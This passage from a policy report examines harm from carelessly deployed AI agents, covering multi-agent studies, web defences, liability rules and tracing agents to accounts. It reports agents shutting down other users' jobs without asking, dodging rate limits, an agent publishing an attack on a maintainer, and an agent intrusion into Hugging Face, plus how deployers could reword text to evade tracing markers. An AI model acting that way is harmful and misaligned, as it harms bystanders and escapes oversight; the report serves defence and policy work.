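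Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points and 1 point with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer who tested the model alone, or tested a team on a different task, would have had little warning of the drop in sepsis detection.

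Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its assigned part. Teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the system, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. These three behaviors explained less of the gap in the news task.

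Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat gave mixed results. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points. The study used only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

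This makes it harder to say which deployers are careful. A deployer who pays for eight extra reviewers has made more effort than one who adds a paragraph appointing a safety lead, but may well end up with the more dangerous product. In Varian's models, more effort never makes the system less safe, but with agent teams the effect depends on whether the deployer knows which precautions work.

### Agents that serve different people

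Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams with one deployer, who could reorganize them. Nobody has that power when agents belonging to different people meet. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated four such situations, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for software releases, a clinic's appointment calendar, or a group order or booking. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with separate agents, one per user, that could message one another.

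The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible outcome. The clinic row is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
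| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, sometimes for a medical reason. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the separate agents. Often that user's agent had sent the request, but another agent completed the order before reading it.

No deployer in these simulations was more careless than the others, so there was no worst deployer to remove. Each user made a reasonable request and each agent had the same model and tools, yet the group did worse. Results were also worse in larger groups. As the number of users sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

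The losses were mostly work left undone, and they fell on people who had agreed to share something, whereas the harm at Hugging Face fell on uninvolved strangers. Agents sharing the computing budget came closer to that kind of harm when they sometimes shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. The deployers' instructions were the same throughout, so the difference came from the models. However, sessions with such interference usually got more valuable work done, so these rates are not a simple ranking of good and bad models.

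At the clinic, giving every agent better instructions raised the success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than for the single agent. For group orders, the platform could block checkout until an agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 sessions with this check, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without it. The platform can impose the checkout rule on its own, but the clinic's remedy requires everyone who deploys an agent to cooperate.

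### How far apart careful and careless deployments might be

None of the four experiments compared careful deployers with careless ones, so the relative harm rate *r* remains unmeasured, but the differences between setups give some idea of its size. In the study by Jha and colleagues, the worst program tried to get around the rate limit 8.5 times as often as the best. If 2% of deployments used the worst program and the rest used the best, that 2% would cause about 15% of this kind of harm, well under half. The mode that keeps an agent working until it succeeds increased these attempts by only about a third.

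For a careless 2% to cause half of the harm, *r* has to be about 49. No single choice in these experiments made that much difference to overall harm, but several together might. An agent that evades limits 8.5 times as often, and runs six times as long before anyone looks at it, would do about 51 times the harm if the two effects multiply, which nobody has tested. Long neglect is plausible, since the matplotlib agent ran for six days after its attack and the agents at OpenAI were active for more than a week before an alarm went off.

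The comparison also leaves out severity. A few intrusions into companies' systems could do more harm than thousands of evaded rate limits. If so, total harm would depend less on how many deployers are careless than on whether the most capable models are among those running without safeguards.

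## Defenses that recipients can put up

The deployers who do the most harm are hard to find, and some will ignore warnings or be outside a court's jurisdiction. Recipients can defend themselves without finding these deployers or getting their cooperation. A spam filter, for example, can stop mail from a careless company, a scammer or a hijacked agent.

If a website turns away 90% of harmful requests, its losses fall by about 90%, whether the requests come from 200 careless deployers or 9,800 careful ones. If more deployers become careless, the site suffers only a tenth of the extra harm it would otherwise have suffered. But this protects only that site, because an agent it turns away can still send harmful requests elsewhere.

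### Filters, blocklists and spare capacity

Mail providers combine blocklists and filters to defend against spam. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam, which a mail server can use to refuse a connection before any message arrives. A filter uses a message's content and the sender's history to estimate how likely the message is to be spam.

Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail's defenses stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If so, no more than about 15 million such messages reach an inbox each day. The reported figures are Google's own, and the announcement doesn't include how many legitimate messages the filters stop by mistake.

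Blocklists work less well for websites. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP* (Hoetzlein, 2025) cites research in which up to 87% of malicious addresses were missing from common public blocklists. An address gets onto a list only after someone has seen it used for abuse, and an attacker can switch to a new address.

A DDoS attack needs a different defense, because the traffic can fill a website's connection before any filter on its server can act. Companies such as Cloudflare run data centers in many cities that share one internet address. Traffic from each infected device goes to a nearby data center, which discards the attack traffic and forwards real visitors' requests to the site. The record attack of December 2025 would have used about 6% of Cloudflare's present capacity.

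The number of careless people who own infected cameras hardly matters to a site with this protection, but it still matters to the ISPs that carry the traffic and to sites without protection.

### Limits on visits

A website can also limit how many requests it accepts from one address in a minute. This would deal with the shopkeeper's price-checking agent, but it does little against many visitors who each stay under the limit.

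Hoetzlein describes such a case at the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which publishes data on local water quality. Its website received more than 150,000 page requests from around the world in 20 days. Hoetzlein estimates that 80% to 95% of them came from AI crawlers and other bots, and says this traffic slowed the site for human visitors. The institute encourages people to reuse its data and offers bulk downloads.

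Most of the requests kept within normal rate limits, so removing a few reckless crawlers would not have solved the problem. The total averaged only one page every 12 seconds, but a small server can struggle under a load that a large company wouldn't notice.

Hoetzlein's tool, Logrip, looks for patterns that people rarely produce, such as visits spread over many hours a day or repeated for more than five days in a row. It also groups neighboring addresses, because some crawlers divide their requests among many machines. The resulting blocklist would have cut the site's traffic by 94%. When Hoetzlein used such lists on two working servers, both immediately responded faster.

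The study did not measure how many people the blocklist would have blocked. If bots really made 95% of the requests, the blocklist might have blocked no people. But if bots made 80%, a 94% cut in requests would have removed at least 70% of human requests. By default, Logrip blocks an address after 100 page requests in a day. A school or office sharing one address could easily exceed that limit.

Some sites use a proof-of-work page, which makes the visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the site shows the content. The browser can solve the puzzle only by trial and error, but the site can check the answer in one step. A person will barely notice a single two-second wait, but a crawler that has to solve a new two-second puzzle for each of a million pages needs about 556 hours of processor time.

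At an assumed price of 3 cents an hour, however, those 556 hours cost only about $17, which won't by itself deter a company that wants the pages. The puzzle is more useful against simple crawlers that can't run it. An agent that operates a real browser will solve it automatically, while a person with an old phone may have to wait much longer than two seconds.

### Blocking by default

Most website owners never change their settings, so a protection company's default can matter more than the options it offers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers in July 2025 unless a site's owner explicitly allowed them.

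A year later Cloudflare announced a further change for sites joining from 15 September 2026. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), the new default applies to any page with advertising and blocks crawlers that collect training data or act for agents, unless the owner opts out. More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare, so one company can protect many inattentive owners at once.

A site can't easily block a visitor it depends on. Google uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products, and Chowdhury notes that the search engine supplies roughly 88% of referral traffic. A small publisher that blocks the crawler loses most of the readers who would have found it through search.

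### Closing the door to contributions

Each submission to an open-source project takes up a maintainer's time. Maintainers can accept submissions only from people they know, ask an existing member to vouch for newcomers, or stop taking outside contributions. Any of these would reduce the work that strangers' agents create, but they also turn away human beginners, some of whom would have become maintainers.

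The two incidents with agents apparently run by individuals show how such rules can fail. The Fedora agent used an established contributor's account, so a ban on newcomers would not have stopped it. The matplotlib maintainers refused the agent's submission, but they could not control what it published elsewhere, and it responded by publishing an attack on one of them.

### How mail providers forced care on senders

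In 2024, Google and Yahoo went further than filtering and began to require certain precautions from bulk senders. Kumaran explained in the October 2023 announcement that many of these senders did not secure their systems properly, and that attackers could hide among them.

According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender is one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts. All mail from the same main domain counts toward the total, and a sender that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. The rules require three kinds of authentication:

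- SPF, a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM, a digital signature on each message, which the recipient checks with a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC, which ties these checks to the sender's address that the reader sees, and tells mail providers what to do with messages that fail.

The penalty depends on which rule the sender breaks.

| What a bulk sender must do | What happens otherwise |
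|---|---|
| Use SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the visible sender's address | Google rejects the mail or puts it in the spam folder |
| Publish a DMARC policy, even one that asks for no action | Google may slow the mail down, and won't help with delivery problems |
| Keep spam complaints below 0.1% and never reach 0.3% | Less mail reaches inboxes. Above 0.3%, Google won't help until the rate has stayed lower for seven days |
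| Offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, and act on it within 48 hours | Google won't help with delivery problems |

Google phased in the penalties, and in November 2025 it began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules. Yahoo has similar requirements. It evaluates mail continuously and may delay messages from domains with high complaint rates.

These rules resemble Varian's negligence rule, under which only those who fall short of a standard pay. But Google can enforce them without suing anyone or finding out where a sender lives. A company that wants its mail to arrive has to meet the standard even if it cares nothing for the people who receive it, so its benefit from taking care, *v*ᵢ, is no longer close to zero.

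The complaint rate is also a better measure of carelessness than most measures used in earlier studies of internet abuse. It counts complaints per message, so a company doesn't look careless just because it is large. The complaints come from the recipients, who know whether they wanted the mail. An equivalent for agents would be the share of each deployer's visits that websites report as harmful.

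### Results of the sender rules

Senders had been slow to adopt authentication voluntarily. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites earlier scans of the million most popular websites, in which between 37% and 54% of domains used SPF.

Senders adopted authentication quickly after the rules took effect. According to Google's results from October 2024, reported by tech360.tv, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion that year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Yahoo told Validity, which sells email marketing tools, that use of authentication had risen by 70%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication in the first 60 days of 2024.

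All these figures come from companies that wrote the rules or sell related products, but *The Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a similar effect from a government order. A 2017 directive required US federal agencies to adopt DMARC in its strictest form within a year. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, so careless organizations can evidently change when someone with power over them requires it.

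The figures show that senders took more precautions, but they don't measure whether people received less unwanted mail. Authentication confirms which domain sent a message, and scammers can authenticate their own domains. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing emails passed DMARC checks in 2020 and 2021, while fewer than half of legitimate emails did. The complaint limit targets unwanted mail more directly, but neither company has published how complaint rates changed.

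The rules also leave out small senders. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery service, 36.9% of senders did not know about the new requirements, though many with low volumes had little to change. A spammer who sends 4,000 messages a day from each of 100 unrelated domains stays below the bulk threshold on every one, so Google's ordinary filters still have to catch that mail.

### How an agent can sign its requests

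Websites could treat agents in a similar way if they knew who ran them. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an automated visitor prove which company or person operates it. On 1 September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft. Chowdhury describes the process, which has five main steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
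2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs details such as the name of the site with the private key. It attaches the signature, an expiry time and the operator's web address.
3. The site, or the company that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the signed details or used a different key.
4. The site can look up the operator in a registry. A companion proposal would give each operator a standard entry with its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect.
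5. The site decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it. The standard does not cover this decision.

The check is cheap, adding about 0.2 milliseconds to each request in Chowdhury's test.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds the operator's private key and that nobody has altered the signed details. A site can therefore reject an impostor who uses the name of a well-known AI company. But the signature doesn't prove that the agent's stated purpose is true or that it will behave well. A hijacked agent's requests still carry valid signatures. If an AI company signs for all its customers, the signature also doesn't show which customer started the agent.

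A scammer can register a new domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. The signature becomes useful when sites connect it to a record of past behavior. Sites may then distrust any operator without a record, which would slow down scammers but also honest newcomers.

Signing is also voluntary. Gmail can refuse mail that lacks authentication because every legitimate company can authenticate its email, but a website can't refuse every unsigned request, since ordinary people's browsers don't sign theirs. It has to tell people and unsigned agents apart in some other way.

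### Recognizing agents that don't sign

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether a site can do this. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or reply in a forum, and sent seven browsing agents to it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks.

The agents used real browsers but didn't behave like people. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, whereas the students' pointers moved across the screen. Some agents pasted text into a form all at once, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly.

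Wang and colleagues trained a program to identify the visitor from these clues. The table gives its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are none.

| Clues | Familiar tasks | A task left out of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details, such as fonts and screen size | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
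| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The perfect score comes from a final test with only about 109 human sessions, so a true error rate of nearly 3% could still have produced no errors. At 3%, a site with a million human visits would wrongly identify 30,000 of them as agents. The students were also a narrow sample, and someone who uses a screen reader or a password manager may move and type differently.

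The program can identify only the seven agents in its training data, and none of them was trying to hide. Wang and colleagues expect agents to become more humanlike. Recognition also takes time. The scores kept improving for about a minute with both kinds of clue, and by then an agent may already have posted its message or finished its purchase.

On the same site, Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which is listed in its directory of verified bots. The researchers think Cloudflare could block Manus because it identified itself. Cloudflare's paid services might block more agents.

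A site that blocks only the agents it can identify gives deployers the wrong incentive, because it rewards agents that stay anonymous. Gmail, by contrast, rewards senders for identifying themselves, because it delivers their mail. For signatures to encourage care, sites would have to treat signed agents better than anonymous ones, such as by giving them a higher limit on requests.

### Who bears the cost

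Defending against someone else's carelessness can be wasteful. If the shopkeeper's agent visits 200 shops and each spends an hour setting up a block, the shops spend 200 hours on a problem that the shopkeeper could have prevented in a few minutes. The shopkeeper loses nothing and may never find out. Filters reduce this waste because each works against many senders, but recipients still pay for them.

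Small organizations are the least able to pay for defenses. A site on Cloudflare's free plan can choose which kinds of crawler to admit and can ask some of them for payment. Chowdhury points out that a publisher that runs its own server has only robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Signing up with a large protection company solves this problem but gives that company more control over who can visit the web.

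Recipients can abuse the power to block agents. A shop might block price-comparison agents because they overload its server, or because it doesn't want customers to find lower prices. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) accept server load, fraud and other people's privacy as reasons for blocking an agent, but reject blocking meant to trap customers or favor a platform's own agent.

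They argue mainly that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place, just as they can choose their browser. In return, the agent should identify itself and show that a user authorized it. Platforms should disclose what they block and why, and should use the mildest restriction that prevents the harm. Bandara and colleagues similarly argue that agents should inherit their users' access, and that sites should limit the rate of requests instead of blocking agents.

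A weakness of the browser comparison is that an agent may use more of the server than its user probably would. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person with the same request. A rate limit could bring the agent's traffic down to a human level, but limits on each visitor don't help when there are too many visitors, as happened with the Ithaca website.

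US law gives platforms more control than these proposals would. Pattison and colleagues cite Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, in which a preliminary injunction suggests that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. If courts adopt that rule, a careful deployer's agent could lose access to a site even if it has never caused harm.

### Good practice against AI-assisted attacks

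Recipients can prevent many break-ins with ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and removing old passwords. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

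The NCSC reasoned that the agents exploited old weaknesses, only faster, more cheaply and more persistently than people do. Their searches also produced a lot of suspicious activity, which made the agents easy to detect. The main attack program was ARTEX, as in Shadowserver's scan. The finding is good evidence that the targets had some ability to defend themselves.

But many organizations don't follow good practice. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, on vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". The out-of-date n8n servers are one example. Organizations also have more updates to install, because AI helps software makers find flaws too. Horne said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

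Partial adoption helps less than the NCSC's finding might suggest. Suppose good practice stops 95% of attacks, and 40% of organizations follow it. If attackers target all organizations equally, 62 of every 100 attacks succeed. Raising adoption to 60% lowers that to 43. If attackers instead pick the organizations with the weakest defenses, the number of successful attacks may barely fall.

Within a single organization, security is closer to a weakest-link problem. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

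The finding may also become outdated. The NCSC expects that future attack programs could be quieter. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it published in December, warns that progress in the leading models changes the risks for every organization. A more capable agent may find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

Good security practice also protects against only some of the harm that agents do. It can keep an intruder out of a hospital's records, but Shambaugh could not have prevented an agent from writing about him by updating his software.

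## Controls on deployers and their suppliers

Voluntary standards mostly reach deployers who are already careful. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, finds this weakness in two US proposals that would reward AI developers for taking precautions. California's SB 813 would let private bodies audit developers and would give those who passed a legal defense against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would give developers a narrower immunity if they published details such as their products' limitations and ways of failing. Haykel warns that developers who are malicious, short of money or poorly motivated could stay out of either scheme. The private auditors would also depend on developers for business, so they might compete by being lenient.

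Advice from government agencies has the same limit. Reducing the harm careless deployers do means either making carelessness expensive or acting through the companies these deployers depend on.

### Deployers who can't pay

Lawsuits discourage carelessness only in those with assets to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this as the judgment-proof problem in the 1980s. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes judgment-proof firms as those without enough assets to cover the damage they might have to pay for. A firm worth $1 million can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to treat a $10 million accident as worse than a $1 million one.

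Suppose a hobbyist's agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage in a year, and a $500 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, a deployer must pay for any harm its agent causes, however careful the deployer was. But if the hobbyist has only $60,000, they can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves them an expected $300 (0.5% of $60,000), which is less than it costs.

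A negligence rule works better in this case. If the court's standard of care requires the precaution, a hobbyist who takes it owes nothing after an accident. A hobbyist who skips it expects to lose 1% of $60,000, or $600, so it makes sense to spend $500 on the precaution.

More generally, let *c* be the cost of the precaution, *p* the chance of harm without it, *d* how much the precaution lowers that chance, and *t* the chance that the victim can trace the deployer and sue. If the damage exceeds the deployer's wealth, the deployer takes the precaution only if that wealth is at least *c*/(*td*) under strict liability or *c*/(*tp*) under negligence. The threshold under negligence is never higher than under strict liability, because *d* can't exceed *p*.

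| Chance that the victim traces the deployer | Wealth needed under strict liability | Wealth needed under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

Poor tracing therefore makes even fairly wealthy deployers behave as if they were judgment-proof. An anonymous deployer, or one in a country where the victim can't sue, has nothing to fear under either rule. The matplotlib agent's deployer was anonymous and came forward by choice.

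### Strict liability and insurance

Under a negligence rule, people harmed by a careful deployer's agent bear the losses themselves. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for lawsuits if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. The answer depends partly on the relative harm rate, which affects how much of the harm comes from careful deployers. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployments, the 9,800 careful ones cause 49% of all harm if each careless deployment is 50 times as harmful as a careful one, and 83% if it is 10 times as harmful.

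Strict liability would compensate these victims if the deployer could pay. It would also affect how many agents deployers run. A company that meets a negligence standard pays nothing for accidents whether it runs ten agents or ten thousand, but under strict liability each additional agent adds to its expected costs.

Negligence is also hard to prove. Haykel points out that a victim usually has to show who caused the harm and that the defendant could have foreseen it, which is difficult when a developer, a deployer and a user all played a part. Courts also lack accepted standards for how carefully someone should build or run an agent. Haykel suggests that if a victim shows that an agent departed from published good practice, the court should presume that the developer is liable unless the developer proves otherwise.

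The victim's own carelessness can also matter. By Haykel's count, four US states and the District of Columbia bar victims from recovering any damages if they were even slightly at fault. If an agent broke into a company's server, the company might lose its case there because it had not installed an update.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of deployers who can't pay. An insurer that has to cover the full $1 million would need to charge the hobbyist at least $10,000 a year without the precaution and $5,000 with it. Spending $500 on the precaution would then save the hobbyist $5,000 in premiums. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the hobbyist took the precaution. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium and neither has a reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

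Trout lists ways insurers limit moral hazard, such as leaving customers to bear part of each loss, monitoring their behavior and refusing to cover those who don't meet safety standards. These methods cost money, so they suit a few large customers better than millions of small ones. Trout recommends a narrow requirement that a few leading AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that they own together. Trout argues that customers already punish companies for faulty products but put less pressure on them to prevent disasters that harm other people. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which could benefit from such a requirement.

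Compulsory insurance would be harder to enforce on hobbyists. The police can check a car's insurance from its license plate, but agents have no equivalent, and many hobbyists would run one uninsured rather than pay $5,000. Insuring suppliers may be more practical, since they could then require precautions from their customers.

### US law in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or how careful a developer has to be. On 9 October the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it didn't specify a penalty.

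Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. Nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, summarizes the AI LEAD Act. *Senate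 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a draft by Senate negotiators.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Deployers | If they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | If they fail to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they know, or should know, can hack |
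| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | When their agents cause harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies | When a product liability claim succeeds, as with other products |
| AI LEAD Act | Deployers | If they substantially modify an AI system or intentionally misuse it |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | If they breach a duty of care |

The two rules for deployers in the table would not cover many careless deployers. The shopkeeper with the price-checking agent doesn't know that the agent will do damage, and overloading a server by accident isn't obviously hacking. The shopkeeper also hasn't substantially modified an AI system or misused one on purpose. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the AI Agent Accountability Act's rule for developers much better, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had deliberately reduced its safeguards.

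Most of the rules in the table apply to developers, who are easier to find than deployers and usually have more money. These rules would give developers, but not careless deployers, a direct reason to take care. Developers could respond by setting safer defaults or imposing stricter conditions on their customers.

Three Harvard researchers suggest treating AI systems as medieval English law treated animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that the researchers would sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization answers for them. A dangerous system with an accountable owner resembles a fierce dog, which the law controls through its owner. A fairly harmless open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified resembles a fox, because no single owner is responsible for it, and a dangerous system that nobody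 controls resembles a wolf.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as an early version of the wolf problem. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it was a wealthy company that victims could identify and sue. An anonymous person running a capable open model would be a better example.

### Safer defaults in agent software

A supplier can reach deployers who never read guidance, just as one change by a camera maker to its factory passwords can protect people who don't know there is a problem. Haykel similarly argues for placing more liability on developers, since they control an agent's design and safety features while users often lack the expertise to change them.

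The experiment in which four agent programs met a server's rate limit suggests how much a default could achieve. Assuming people used the four programs equally, attempts to get around the limit would fall by 82% if every program behaved like the best one. Deployers would only have to install an update.

Deployers will keep some defaults longer than others. A deployer loses little if an agent waits before retrying a request to an overloaded server, and may not notice. Having to approve each action is more of a nuisance, which is probably why most OpenClaw users choose "allow always". A default that interrupts people may therefore fail with the deployers it is meant for. Defaults also do little against malicious deployers, because anyone can remove a limit from open-source software.

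Suppliers don't always have a reason to offer cautious defaults. A model company that charges by usage earns money from an agent that keeps retrying, and customers may prefer a competitor's more persistent agent. Liability for developers would make offering less cautious defaults more costly.

### Suspensions and identity checks

Model companies can also suspend a harmful deployer's account. Anthropic did this in 2025 to the group that used Claude for espionage. Since nearly all leading agents rely on three model families, a few companies could cut off many deployers without finding out where they live.

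Suspensions achieve more when the company notices the harm quickly and the deployer is slow to return. If the company takes *s* days to suspend each account and the deployer takes *n* days to get a new one, the suspensions keep the deployer inactive for *n*/(*s* + *n*) of the time.

| Days until suspension | Days until the deployer returns | Share of time inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
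| 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 1 | 30 | 97% |

Identity checks would slow a suspended deployer's return. Seized attack services often came back quickly because a new domain name is easy to get, whereas a spammer who loses a merchant account needs a bank to approve a new one. If model companies verified customers' identities and shared lists of suspended customers, a suspended deployer would need a new identity as well as a new email address.

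These checks have drawbacks. Some people have good reasons to use AI anonymously, and criminals can use stolen identities. The checks also help less if even one capable supplier doesn't do them, because deployers can go there instead. For a deployer like the shopkeeper, a warning and a temporary limit on the agent would probably be enough.

### Tracing an agent to an account

A company can't suspend an account until it knows which one is responsible, and nothing links the victim's record of an agent's visits to the model company's record of the account. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two:

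1. The victim reports the agent to an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a marker in something the agent will read. On the competitor's price page, it could be an invented product name that appears nowhere else.
3. The agent reads the page and sends the text to its model. The authorized body notes the time.
4. The body asks each model company to search its records for the marker within a short period around that time.
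5. A company that finds the marker can identify the account. It can then warn the deployer, slow the agent down, close the account or, after a proper legal request, reveal who owns it.

Each company searches its own records, so the authorized body never sees other customers' conversations. The deployer doesn't have to cooperate or register in advance. This is an advantage over signed requests, from which a website learns nothing about an agent that doesn't sign.

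An exact marker, such as a reference code, works well if the deployer isn't trying to hide. In the tests by Chocron and colleagues, a search found every such code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it because the agent's software shortened or reformatted the text first. When an AI model extracted the content of a web page before the agent saw it, the eight most durable kinds of marker still got through more than 60% of the time.

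A malicious deployer can use software to reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys exact codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with certain topics. A single trait is too common to identify anybody, so the authorized body secretly picks several from a long list. The table shows results with five traits, where a match required at least four on web pages and in hacking tasks, and at least three in conversations.

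| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found when the deployer knew the full list and rewrote those traits | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Using more traits made evasion harder. With nine traits, the search still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting. Rewriting also damaged the agent's work, because the traits were part of the information it needed. In one set of hacking tasks, the agent solved 17% after rewriting, down from 39%.

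The false matches are a serious problem for a large model company. If 10,000 conversations are under way during the search, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting reduced the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but found only 79% of marked conversations. Repeating the search with different traits would narrow the list, but a match on traits alone is enough to investigate an account, not to close it.

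The tests used artificial conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a model company's real records. The method also requires the agent to come back, as the price-checking agent would when it rechecks the same page. An agent that sends one false tip and never returns would leave no opportunity to place a marker.

### Models that deployers run themselves

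The method covers any model that a company hosts, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. It doesn't cover a deployer who runs such a model on their own computers, because no supplier keeps a record of what the agent reads. Account suspensions and identity checks don't affect that deployer either.

How serious this gap is depends on how capable open-weight models are. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (July 2026) wrote that the best Chinese open-weight models had historically been six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, although some tests showed that the newest models were competitive on certain tasks. In December the best ones were still some months behind.

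If open-weight models continue to lag behind closed ones by the same amount, one could match today's public closed models by late 2027. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run it without supervision. Until then, controls at the model companies could give recipients time to fix vulnerabilities, and many would need to, because attackers often exploit old weaknesses.

The maker of an open-weight model can leave dangerous abilities out before publishing it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the previous model had scored 33%, so general progress had added far more hacking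 ability than the removal took away.

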